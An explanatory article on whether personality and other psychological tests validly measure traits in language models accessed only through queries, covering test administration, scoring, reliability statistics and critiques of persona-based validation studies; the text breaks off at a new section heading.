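# Validity of personality and other psychological tests for language models without access to their weights

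## What does it mean to measure a trait in a model you can only query?

Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological qualities that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence, anxiety or sociability. In the past few years, researchers have applied its tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They send a model a personality questionnaire as text, collect the replies, and score them by the rules psychologists use for people. Often they have only query access, which means they can send prompts and read the output but can't see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its internal activity. Engineers call a system that can only be studied this way a black box.

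People want these measurements for different reasons. A company choosing a model for a product cares how the model comes across to customers, and developers already treat manner as adjustable. The section on personality and writing style in *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, describes GPT-6 Astra's tendency to give detailed, formatted replies and supplies wording to counter it. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the field, adds safety and alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as people intend. Some social scientists want to use models in place of human participants in surveys and experiments.

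Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that using a score to describe what a model does under stated prompts requires less support than using it to claim that the model simulates people. A simulation has to reproduce the answers of a specified human population, even when the researcher changes the prompt format or task design.

### Inferring a trait from answers

A trait is a lasting tendency to think or act in a certain way, unlike a passing state such as a bad mood. Psychologists infer traits from many small pieces of evidence because any one answer depends partly on chance details of wording and occasion, and some of these effects cancel out over many answers. A construct is the theoretical quality a test is meant to measure, and an item is a single statement, question or task in the test.

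The most widely used set of human personality traits is the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion, agreeableness (warmth towards others) and neuroticism (proneness to distress). The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of test items, offers a 50-item questionnaire with ten items for each trait. It calls openness "Intellect/Imagination" and uses "Emotional Stability" for the opposite end of neuroticism. Respondents rate how accurately each statement describes them, from 1 ("Very Inaccurate") to 5 ("Very Accurate"). A test in which respondents describe themselves is called a self-report. The *Big Five Inventory* (BFI), another common self-report questionnaire, is similar but has 44 items.

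"Am the life of the party" is a forward-keyed item for extraversion because agreeing with it raises the score, while "Don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed because agreeing with it lowers the score. Under IPIP's scoring rule, the scorer keeps ratings on forward-keyed items as they are and flips those on reverse-keyed items, so that 5 becomes 1 and 2 becomes 4. The scorer then adds up the ten numbers for a total between 10 and 50.

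Keying affects how much a habit of agreeing distorts a score. Suppose a respondent marks "Very Accurate" for every statement. The extraversion scale has five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items, so the total is 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30, exactly the midpoint, and the habit cancels out. The emotional stability scale has only two forward-keyed items and eight reverse-keyed ones, so the same habit gives 2 × 5 + 8 × 1 = 18 and makes the respondent look distinctly anxious. Even an honest total means little by itself, so psychologists compare it with the scores of a norm group, a sample of other respondents, to see whether it is high or ordinary.

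### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a measurement gives consistent results across items, wordings and occasions. Psychologists check it by giving the same test again later (test–retest reliability), giving an equivalent version with different wording (parallel forms), or seeing whether the items for one trait agree with each other (internal consistency). They usually report the result as a coefficient, where 1 means perfect consistency. The figures for people are respectable. Lin cites test–retest values of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for a revised version of the Big Five Inventory, and IPIP lists 0.75 over a year for a four-item extraversion scale.

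The classical theory of testing treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and random error E. Reliability is then the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Random error also weakens the test's correlation with anything else. The highest correlation a researcher can expect to observe is the square root of the test's reliability. If the reliability is 0.40, that limit is about 0.63, even with a perfect measure of the other quantity. An unreliable personality score therefore cannot predict behaviour well, even if the trait is real.

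Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score. High reliability does not guarantee validity, because an error that shifts every score the same way leaves the scores consistent. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time but does not measure the water's actual temperature.

Most of the argument about language models depends on the word "interpretation" in that definition. A questionnaire is valid only for a particular interpretation of its scores. Someone might have good evidence for reading a conscientiousness score as a description of a person's habits but none for using it to pick employees. This is the standard position in the testing profession, and it is codified in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association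 (AERA) publishes jointly with two partner bodies. A new kind of respondent changes what the score could mean, so, as Lin points out, a scale validated on people does not stay valid merely because a model can produce plausible answers to it.

The IPIP questionnaire relies on assumptions about its respondents that may not hold for language models. Its instructions ask respondents to compare themselves with people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age. A language model has neither a sex nor an age, so it is hard to say what comparison its ratings would express. According to IPIP's guidance, the order of the items and the number of response options also make little difference to results. That may well be true of people, but it has to be checked for models.

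Researchers disagree about how much a valid interpretation requires. Lin draws on the view of Borsboom and colleagues (2004) that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the respondent and differences in it cause differences in the score. Agreement with "I worry about the future" would then count as evidence of anxiety only in something capable of anxiety, and Lin doubts that current models have what human anxiety presupposes, such as a persisting self. Ye and colleagues require less, defining a construct in a language model as a systematic pattern in its responses, with no claim about an underlying psychological state. This definition makes "this model is extraverted" much easier to defend, but the claim still needs evidence, because a pattern confined to the questionnaire would not help a company choose a chatbot.

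Psychologists sort the evidence for an interpretation into five kinds. The examples here apply them to language models and mostly follow Lin.

- Content: do the items cover the construct? A test of moral reasoning made up only of trolley problems (dilemmas about whom a runaway tram should hit) leaves out care, virtue and most of everyday ethics.
- Response process: does the respondent reach its answers in the way the interpretation assumes? A model can produce agreement with "I feel anxious in social situations" because such phrases occur together in its training text.
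- Internal structure: do the items group as the theory predicts? If answers to a Big Five questionnaire fall into three clusters or seven, the five totals may not stand for five traits.
- Relations to other variables: do scores go along with the things they should go along with? A model that scores high on conscientiousness should also complete its tasks accurately.
- Consequences: what happens when people use the score in this way? A researcher might instruct a chat model to pose as members of a demographic group, then publish its scores as that group's psychological profile.

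These are parts of a single argument, and strength in one does not make up for a gap in another. Bad consequences count against an interpretation only when they result from a fault in the measurement, as in the last example. Being limited to queries interferes most with the second kind, because the tester cannot see the process.

### What a model returns to a query

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far:

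$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\,\theta)$$

Here x_t is the next token, x_{<t} is everything before it, and θ stands for the weights. The software that runs the model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

Suppose a model answers a questionnaire item on a scale from 1 to 5, and gives the five digits probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.20. If the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), the answer is 4 every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, the answer is 4 in about half of all runs and 1 in about one run out of twenty. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a 4 rises to about 0.77, and at 2 it falls to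 about 0.34.

One reply is a single draw from a distribution. A tester who sets the temperature to zero gets nearly perfect consistency, but Lin notes that this may be the setting least representative of how people ordinarily use the model. Repeating the question at a higher temperature shows more of the distribution. However, a researcher who analyses a thousand replies from one model as if they came from a thousand participants will report far too much certainty.

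Training shapes these probabilities in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, which may well include published personality questionnaires. In post-training, developers adjust the model using human-written examples and human ratings of its replies. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes it answer a questionnaire instead of, say, adding more items to the list. Most public models have gone through both stages, so their questionnaire scores partly reflect what raters liked.

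The text before the question also affects the answer. Providers usually put a system prompt before the user's message, with instructions about tone, role and limits, and users of consumer apps normally do not see it. Earlier questions and answers also belong to x_{<t}, so the reply to item 30 depends in part on the replies to items 1 to 29. A tester therefore measures a model together with a system prompt, the conversation so far and a sampling setting.

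### Levels of access

How much of this a tester can control or observe depends on the way in.

| Access | What the tester controls | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | The user's message | Text, produced under the provider's own system prompt |
| Programming interface (API) | The messages, the system prompt and sometimes the temperature | Text |
| API with log probabilities | The same | Text, plus the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens |
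| Downloadable weights | Everything, including further training | Every probability and all internal activity |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call query-only access black-box, limited access to internals (in which they include log probabilities) grey-box, and full access white-box. Access to log probabilities greatly reduces the number of queries a questionnaire requires. In the invented example, one query would give the 0.50 directly. A tester who sees only text would need about 400 repetitions of that item to estimate the figure to within five percentage points, and the questionnaire has 49 other items.

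In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least query access. It works the same way whatever the underlying technology, is easy to repeat, and reveals behaviour that definitely belongs to the system in question. They also grant that it leaves some things hidden, including the developers' intentions. Charnock and colleagues argue that having only query access keeps evaluators from reaching high-confidence results. They are writing about dangerous capabilities, but the worry seems to apply with more force to traits, because a single answer can show that a model is able to do something but not what it generally tends to do.

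Testers can seldom choose how much access they get to a model. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that the most powerful models run on their providers' machines and that outsiders can only query them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide whether to give outsiders any further access. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold log probabilities, because outsiders can use them to infer details of a model's size and architecture. Testers don't face these limits with models whose weights can be downloaded, but networks this complex are hard to interpret even with full access.

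Some of the newest models lack even the ordinary controls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to leave temperature out of their requests, and both models always generate reasoning before they reply. OpenAI accepts temperature and log-probability settings only when a request turns reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. A psychologist testing Astra therefore gets only text, sampled at a setting OpenAI has chosen, and the model behind the endpoint (a named service address) can change.

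## How is a psychological test given to a model?

A tester with only query access must convert a printed questionnaire into messages, then convert the replies into numbers. Researchers do this in different ways, and choices that seem minor can change the score.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 29 personality and risk-taking tests to 56 models. They illustrate the scoring of neuroticism with two statements, the forward-keyed "I worry about things" and the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool". If a model answers 2 to the first and 4 to the second on a five-point scale, one line of arithmetic turns those answers into a neuroticism score. The researcher has to make several decisions to obtain the answers in the first place.

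### Choosing the questionnaire and the wording

Meyer and colleagues took their personality items from the IPIP-NEO-300, a Big Five questionnaire of 300 statements. Having many items makes the average scores more stable, and answers from 20,993 people are available for comparison. The questionnaire also has similar numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items (33 and 27 for neuroticism), whereas many widely used questionnaires have few reverse-keyed items or none. A short questionnaire such as the 44-item BFI takes fewer queries. Whichever questionnaire the tester picks, it may have been in the model's training data, perhaps with its scoring key, and the tester can rarely find out from queries alone. Writing new items reduces that risk, but then there are no human answers to compare the results with.

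The tester then gives the model an instruction, which typically asks how accurately a statement describes it, lists the five response labels and requests a single digit. Meyer and colleagues kept the wording that human respondents saw, which makes the comparison with people cleaner but leaves in phrases that only make sense for people. Other testers tell the model to answer even though it is an AI, or ask for a short explanation before the number. The model then predicts the digit partly from its explanation, so explaining first can change the rating. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a described person or character, so the score describes the model playing that part.

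Chat apps add the provider's system prompt, so a score obtained through an API may be a poor guide to the chatbot most people use. The model version can also matter. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces software for measuring personality traits in model text, describes complaints that an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was wordy and used too many emojis on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Testers should therefore record the model version and whether they used an API or a chat app.

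### One conversation or many

People filling in a questionnaire can see or remember their earlier answers. A tester can reproduce this for a model by putting all the items in one message or sending them one at a time in the same conversation. Later answers then depend on earlier ones. If the model has just rated "I worry about things" 2, it predicts its next answer from text that includes that 2, and a 4 for "I keep my cool" fits it well. The items may agree with each other mainly because the model's earlier answers were in the text, and a tester who computes internal consistency could mistake this agreement for evidence of a trait.

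Meyer and colleagues sent every item in a new conversation, so earlier items could not affect the answer and the order of the items did not matter. This method takes many more queries. Ten repeats of 300 items require 3,000 queries per model, compared with ten if each message contains the whole questionnaire. The human respondents did not take the test this way, which offsets some of the comparability gained by giving people and models identical wording.

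Some consumer apps add saved preferences or memories of earlier chats even to a new conversation, and a tester can switch these off only where the app allows it.

### Temperature and the number of repeats

If a service accepts a temperature setting, the tester can fix or vary it. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave six models the BFI-2, a revised version of the BFI, at several temperatures and found that trait expression depended on the setting. Researchers should therefore report the temperature with any score they publish.

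Some services fix the temperature, but the number of repeats is always up to the tester, within the budget. Suppose, as in the example in the previous section, that a model gives the answers 1 to 5 to an item with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.20. Its average answer is 3.70, with a standard deviation σ of about 1.05. If all K items of a scale had that spread, and the tester sent each one n times in a fresh conversation, the standard error of the scale's average would be

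$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

For one item, ten repeats leave a standard error of 0.33. For the 60 neuroticism items together, the standard error is 0.14 after one pass and 0.04 after ten. A tester who wants only the trait score therefore needs few repeats, while one who wants to study single items needs many. Repeats reduce only sampling noise, so they don't remove the bias if the instruction pushes every answer upwards.

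### Getting a number out of the reply

The simplest way to extract an answer is to search the reply for a digit with a text pattern, called a regular expression. Simple patterns sometimes pick the wrong digit. If the reply is "On a scale of 1 to 5, I would say 4", a program that takes the first digit records a 1. Testers catch such errors by reading a sample of the replies.

Another method, constrained generation, prevents the model from writing anything but an allowed answer. When the model answers, the software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose a model would begin a refusal with probability 0.60, and the digits 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.02, 0.04, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.02. After rescaling, the digit 3 has a probability of 0.60 and a refusal has a probability of zero. The tester gets an answer to every question, including those the model would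 mostly have declined.

Meyer and colleagues extracted answers from their 46 open-source models using constrained generation, and from the ten proprietary ones by matching text patterns. Differences between the two groups could therefore be partly due to the extraction method.

If the service returns log probabilities, the tester can compute the average answer from a single query:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k}$$

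Here p_k is the probability of the digit k. With the probabilities from the previous section, the result is 3.70, while a tester who recorded only the most likely answer would get 4. The method works well when the reply starts with the digit, but less well when the most likely first word is "I" or "Sure", or when the service lists too few tokens to include all five digits. If a model reasons before it replies, the digit probabilities also depend on the reasoning it happened to generate, so one query no longer gives the full spread of answers.

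Testers need a rule for handling refusals. A model may reply that, as an AI, it has no feelings and cannot worry. Some testers ask again until they get a number, but if the model refuses nine times out of ten, that number represents only a tenth of its replies. Recording a refusal as a 3 on a five-point scale gives the model a middling score for an item it never rated. Leaving the item out seems more honest, but if the model declines mostly items about feelings, its neuroticism score will depend on the remaining items. A tester should at least publish the refusal rate. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) treats it as a measure of a test's quality, alongside reliability and two kinds of validity. Outsiders also can't always tell whether the model declined or the provider's separate filter blocked the reply.

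### From answers to a score

The tester now has a 2 for "I worry about things" and a 4 for "I keep my cool". Recoding the reverse-keyed 4 turns it into 6 − 4 = 2, and the neuroticism score is the average:

$$\frac{2 + (6 - 4)}{2} = 2$$

This is on the calm side of the midpoint, which is 3. A tester who forgot to recode would average 2 and 4, get 3, and report a calm model as average.

Averaging discards some information. A model that answers 4 both to a statement that it worries and to a reverse-scored statement that it keeps its cool gets (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. A model that answers 3 to both gets the same score. The raw answers are worth keeping because only they show whether a model contradicted itself or stayed neutral.

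The way of averaging also makes a small difference when the two kinds of item are unequal in number. Meyer and colleagues estimate the trait from the average raw answer to the forward-keyed items, R_f, and the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, R_r, with m as the midpoint of the scale:

$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f - R_r)$$

For the example, this gives 3 + ½(2 − 4) = 2, as before. The two methods differ for a model that answers 5 to all 60 neuroticism items. The plain average of its recoded answers is (33 × 5 + 27 × 1) / 60 = 3.2, which is slightly neurotic only because more items are forward-keyed than reverse-keyed. The formula weights both kinds of item equally and gives exactly 3.

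### Choices, scenarios and gambles

These methods all produce a model's description of itself. In Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, the researcher Gregory Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can rate itself as very agreeable on a questionnaire and still act aggressively in real tasks. *The Personality Illusion* found that models' self-reported traits do not reliably predict their behaviour. Researchers have also tested models with several formats from psychology that rely less on self-rating.

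In a forced-choice test, the model picks which of two statements describes it better, for example "I finish what I start" or "I enjoy meeting new people". If both statements are equally flattering, the model can't pick the nicer one, and it can't agree with everything because there is no rating scale. The tester should present each pair in both orders, in case the model favours the first option. The drawback is that the scores are relative. If a test compares each of the Big Five traits once with each of the others and gives a point to the trait chosen, every model gets ten points in total, an average of two per trait. The scores can show that a model leans more towards conscientiousness than towards extraversion, but not that it is more conscientious than another model. Statistical models for such data can estimate trait levels that are comparable between language models, but only under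 further assumptions.

A situational judgement test describes an event and offers several courses of action. For example, a model might read that a colleague's report contains an error an hour before the deadline, then choose whether to correct it, tell the colleague or send it as it is. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* introduced a large test of this kind, called TRAIT. It expands the items of the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire on narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, into 8,000 detailed scenarios, 112 times the original number. In the paper's own comparison, TRAIT had fewer refusals and higher reliability than earlier personality tests for models. Such tests depend on a key that assigns each option to a trait, and the right assignment is not always obvious. Telling the colleague, for instance, could count as conscientious or as considerate. These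 tests also still measure only what the model says it would do.

In behavioural tasks, the model makes the choice itself. In a lottery task, option A might pay $50 for certain and option B $100 with a probability of one half. Both have an expected value of $50, so a respondent who picks B seems to like risk. Meyer and colleagues stress that the gamble has to be option A in other problems. A respondent who likes risk will then pick B in the first problem and A in the others. A model that picks B every time may favour the letter B or the second position. The tester must balance the labels when designing the task, because they can't tell from a query why the model chose B.

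The risk tests that Meyer and colleagues used also include decisions from experience, in which respondents learn the odds by drawing outcomes instead of reading them. With a text-only model, the tester has to simulate the draws and report each result in the conversation. The money is imaginary in any version, so the model gains or loses nothing by its choice. A lottery task is closer to behaviour than a self-rating is, but still quite different from the decisions a model makes when it runs software or handles a customer's account.

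### Open text and its judges

The tester can also let the model write freely instead of choosing from fixed options, and ask judges to rate what it writes. This resembles an informant report in psychology, in which someone else rates the person. It avoids effects from the order of the options, but the score also depends on the judges.

Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff tried both approaches in a November 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, they compared 70 people with seven models: ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 2, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Orca 2, and Meta's Llama-3. Everyone answered in German. The participants first rated statements about the Big Five and self-esteem, then wrote about their interests, their hopes for the future and how they typically behave under stress. The researchers questioned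 each model ten times, which brought the total to 140 texts. The models described themselves fairly consistently across the ten runs, and as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people described themselves.

Ten people and six chatbots then judged the texts. The human judges rated the models' texts higher than the human ones on every trait, especially emotional stability. The chatbot judges tended to rate the human writers higher on openness and self-esteem than the human judges did, so the choice of judge affected the result. The judges also guessed whether a person or a model had written each text. The human judges were right 83% of the time and the chatbots 67%, although the two best chatbots, Gemma and Gemini, did about as well as the average human judge.

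The questionnaires and the human judges agreed on emotional stability, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks. The texts were self-descriptions, so a judge who read that a model stays calm under stress was largely rating the same claim the model had made on the questionnaire. The judges could also usually tell which texts came from a machine, so their ratings may partly reflect what they expect of machines. The 70 model texts came from only seven models, several of which were years old when the study was published.

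Human judges are slow and expensive, so larger projects use a language model as the judge and check a sample of its decisions against people. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, had a model judge 48,540 simulated conversations for specific good and bad behaviours. Its verdicts matched the majority of the expert raters in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The usual correction for lucky agreement is Cohen's kappa:

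$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report a kappa of 0.667, which implies that p_e was about one half. The judge's agreement was therefore about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Their criteria described observable behaviour, and agreement could well be lower for a less clearly defined quality such as warmth.

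Commercial testers also use the judged format. *AI Model Evaluations*, the testing company Artificial Analysis' catalogue of its benchmarks, includes AA-PersonalityBench (October 2026), which measures how models communicate, not whether their replies are correct. It covers 30 judged personality traits, which the company combines into eight indexes, and 21 measured characteristics of communication. "Personality" here means manner of writing, which is probably what a company choosing a chatbot wants to know. The dataset is private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions cover the traits.

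The catalogue does not explain how AA-PersonalityBench scales its scores, which affects how they can be compared. On an absolute scale, a model's score depends only on its own replies and the judge, while on a relative scale it also depends on the other models in the test. Suppose the raw scores on a trait run from 4 to 8, and the tester rescales them so that the lowest model gets 0 and the highest gets 100. A model with a raw score of 6 gets 50. If a new model then gets a raw score of 12, the model with 6 drops to 25, although its raw score has not changed. Elo ratings, which Artificial Analysis derives from pairwise comparisons in some of its other benchmarks, are also relative, because only the differences between ratings are meaningful.

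## What is the best evidence that the tests work?

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the most thorough case for giving personality tests to language models. The team, from Google DeepMind, Cambridge and two other universities, checked models' scores against the standards that psychologists apply to human tests. They later extended the preprint to 18 models, the newest from August 2024, and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The abstract limits the main finding to "some" models "under specific prompting configurations".

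### How one model became 1,250 respondents

Psychologists validate a questionnaire mostly through correlations, which require respondents who differ. If everyone gets the same extraversion score, that score can't correlate with anything. A model given the same prompt repeatedly produces either identical answers or random variation, so Serapio-García and colleagues varied the prompt to create differences.

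The researchers prompted the model to match its answers to a short description of a person. The 50 descriptions came from PersonaChat, a public collection of fictional profiles, and mostly cover everyday life ("I'm allergic to peanuts. I'll one day own a ferret."). The researchers combined them with five phrases for introducing a statement and five wordings of the rating scale, which gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents.

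Each of these 1,250 respondents answered 419 items, so every model gave 523,750 answers. The items included the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item BFI, and tests of emotion, aggression, values and creativity. The researchers sent every item separately, so that earlier replies couldn't influence later ones, and recorded the model's most probable answer, which removed sampling noise. Because they reused the same combinations for every test, they could pair a simulated respondent's score on one questionnaire with its score on another.

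### What the scores had to show

The team counted a trait as validly measured only if the scores passed every check. One was internal consistency, which psychologists usually measure with Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here k is the number of items, σ_i² is the variance of item i across respondents, and σ_X² is the variance of the total score. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. If they rise and fall together, the total varies much more and alpha approaches one. The researchers required at least 0.70 on alpha and on two related coefficients. One coefficient alone can mislead, as with Google's PaLM 62B, for which McDonald's omega was above 0.99 on every trait while alpha fell as low as −0.55.

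Convergent validity means that two tests of the same trait agree. The researchers correlated each IPIP-NEO score with the matching BFI score and looked for a correlation of at least 0.60. Discriminant validity means that tests of different traits do not agree too closely. IPIP-NEO extraversion should correlate much more strongly with BFI extraversion than with BFI agreeableness, and the researchers wanted an average gap of at least 0.40 between such correlations. Without this second check, a model could pass the first by playing some characters as pleasant in every respect and others as unpleasant in every respect, because its scores on all the traits would then agree.

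Criterion validity means scores relate to other qualities as they do in people. Extraverted people report more positive emotion, for example, and agreeable people report less aggression. In Flan-PaLM 540B, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security.

### Which models passed

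The table gives the preprint's detailed figures. The number in a model's name is usually its size in billions of weights. Base models have been pre-trained but not instruction-tuned.

| Model | Lowest alpha, five IPIP-NEO traits | Average convergent correlation | Average discriminant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six base models | −0.63 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.05 | −0.24 to 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
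| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
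| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The last seven models reach all three thresholds, and the team rated their criterion validity as at least neutral to good. Two of the passes are doubtful, because the preprint's summary table gives gaps of 0.39 for Llama 2-Chat 70B and 0.38 for GPT-4o mini, just below the cut-off. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why the discriminant check is needed. Its answers were consistent and its scores on the two questionnaires agreed, but the scores did not separate the traits enough.

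The base models' failures are good evidence that the method does not automatically produce favourable statistics. Llama 2 70B received the same prompts as Llama 2-Chat 70B, yet its average convergent correlation was zero. Instruction tuning clearly made a difference, and among tuned models the larger ones generally did better. Serapio-García and colleagues note that reading comprehension and reasoning also improve with instruction tuning and size, and they suggest that the same mechanisms are responsible. If so, the coefficients may largely measure how well a model understands a description and answers consistently with it.

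### Turning a trait up and down

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote the trait itself into the prompt. They used 104 adjectives, mostly from a list that psychologists use to describe the Big Five traits, and added qualifiers to create nine levels of each trait. At level seven for extraversion, the description ended "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." At level nine, each adjective had "extremely" in front of it.

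The scores followed the instructions closely. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the IPIP-NEO score was at least 0.80. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, almost the full scale, while Mistral 7B Instruct's rose only from 2.32 to 3.10. Setting all five traits at once reduced the average gap between scores at the lowest and highest levels from 3.67 points to 2.53 for Flan-PaLM 540B, and from about 3.1 to 1.3 for Llama 2-Chat 70B.

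To test whether the changes also appeared outside questionnaires, the team gave the same descriptions to the largest model in each of four families and asked each model to write Facebook status updates. A program called Apply Magic Sauce, which estimates personality from text, scored the posts. Questionnaire scores and text scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people.

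This evidence is useful to a developer who has written a persona prompt, because it suggests that a questionnaire can show roughly how the persona will come across in writing. It is weaker evidence of a trait in the model, because the prompt specified the level of extraversion and both the ratings and the posts followed it. With GPT-4o, the requested level correlated at 0.98 with the questionnaire score and at 0.83 with the text score. If the two scores had only the prompt in common, they would still correlate at about 0.98 × 0.83 = 0.81.

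The comparison with people is also uneven, because the prompts covered every level from extremely low to extremely high, while most people are in the middle. A wider spread raises correlations, so the figure of 0.67 doesn't mean that the questionnaire works better on models than on people.

### The actor and the characters

An actor who plays 50 characters might answer a personality test convincingly as each of them. The timid characters would score low on extraversion and the bold ones high, and a second test would give similar results. A psychologist would learn that the actor plays characters well, but not whether the actor is shy.

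The statistics have the same limitation. Write the score of model m under description p as

$$S_{mp} = \mu_m + d_{mp}$$

where μ_m is the model's average over all the descriptions and d_mp is the departure from that average under one of them. Serapio-García and colleagues calculated each coefficient within one model, across descriptions. Adding a constant to every score leaves all the correlations unchanged, so these coefficients depend only on d_mp. If an update raised every one of a model's agreeableness scores by half a point, alpha and the convergent correlation would be exactly the same as before.

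μ_m is an average over invented people, so even it is not the model's default tendency. To measure the default, a tester would leave out the description of a person and use the system prompt that customers get. But the model would then have only one score per trait, which is too few to calculate a correlation. Validating default scores therefore requires testing many models. Whether human trait categories describe the differences between models is a separate question.

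The number of respondents therefore depends on the claim. For a claim about how well GPT-4o plays characters, the respondents are the characters, and there are 50 of them, not 1,250. Each appears 25 times with slightly different wording around the question. Statisticians correct for such repetition with a formula for the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of observations, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Suppose the 25 versions of one character give scores that correlate at 0.80. The 1,250 observations then carry about as much information as 62 independent ones. A correlation of 0.60 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.74, instead of the 0.56 to 0.63 obtained by treating all the observations as independent. The strongest results would easily hold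 up after this correction, but a model near a cut-off might no longer pass. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in an appendix. They write that repeating the same personas does not supply enough random individual variation for factor analysis, the usual method for checking how items group, so they report only an exploratory version.

For a claim about one model's tendencies, all the replies come from a single respondent. Lin accepts that repeated answers in fresh conversations may be independent draws from that model's distribution. A thousand draws estimate that distribution precisely, just as a thousand blood pressure readings from one person give a precise figure for that person. But those readings are almost no help in estimating how much people differ. The replies also share the same weights and training, so a model that misreads an item may misread it in every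 role. Lin gives the example of a wisdom-of-crowds experiment, in which averaging people's guesses cancels out their independent errors. Simulated participants did not reproduce the effect because they behaved like a single body of knowledge. For a claim about language models in general, the sample is 18 models, many of them closely related.

How reliable a test appears can depend on which characters the model plays, because the variation in scores comes from the characters. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the BFI and several related tests. With 150 PersonaChat descriptions, alpha reached 0.70 on all 13 scales for GPT-4 and on 11 for GPT-3.5. They then used 1,000 descriptions based on real participants in a BBC survey, which listed facts such as age, sex, occupation and income. With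 these, alpha reached 0.70 on only four scales for GPT-4 and three for GPT-3.5.

A likely reason is that demographic facts reveal less about personality, so the characters differed less on each trait. Suppose a scale has ten items, each with a variance of 0.5 that is unrelated to the trait. If the characters' trait levels have a variance of 0.5, alpha is 0.91. If their trait levels have a variance of only 0.05, alpha is 0.50, even with the same model and questions. A published alpha therefore depends on the characters as well as the model, and a tester can't assume it will hold for a different set of characters.

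### When the theory is in the training text

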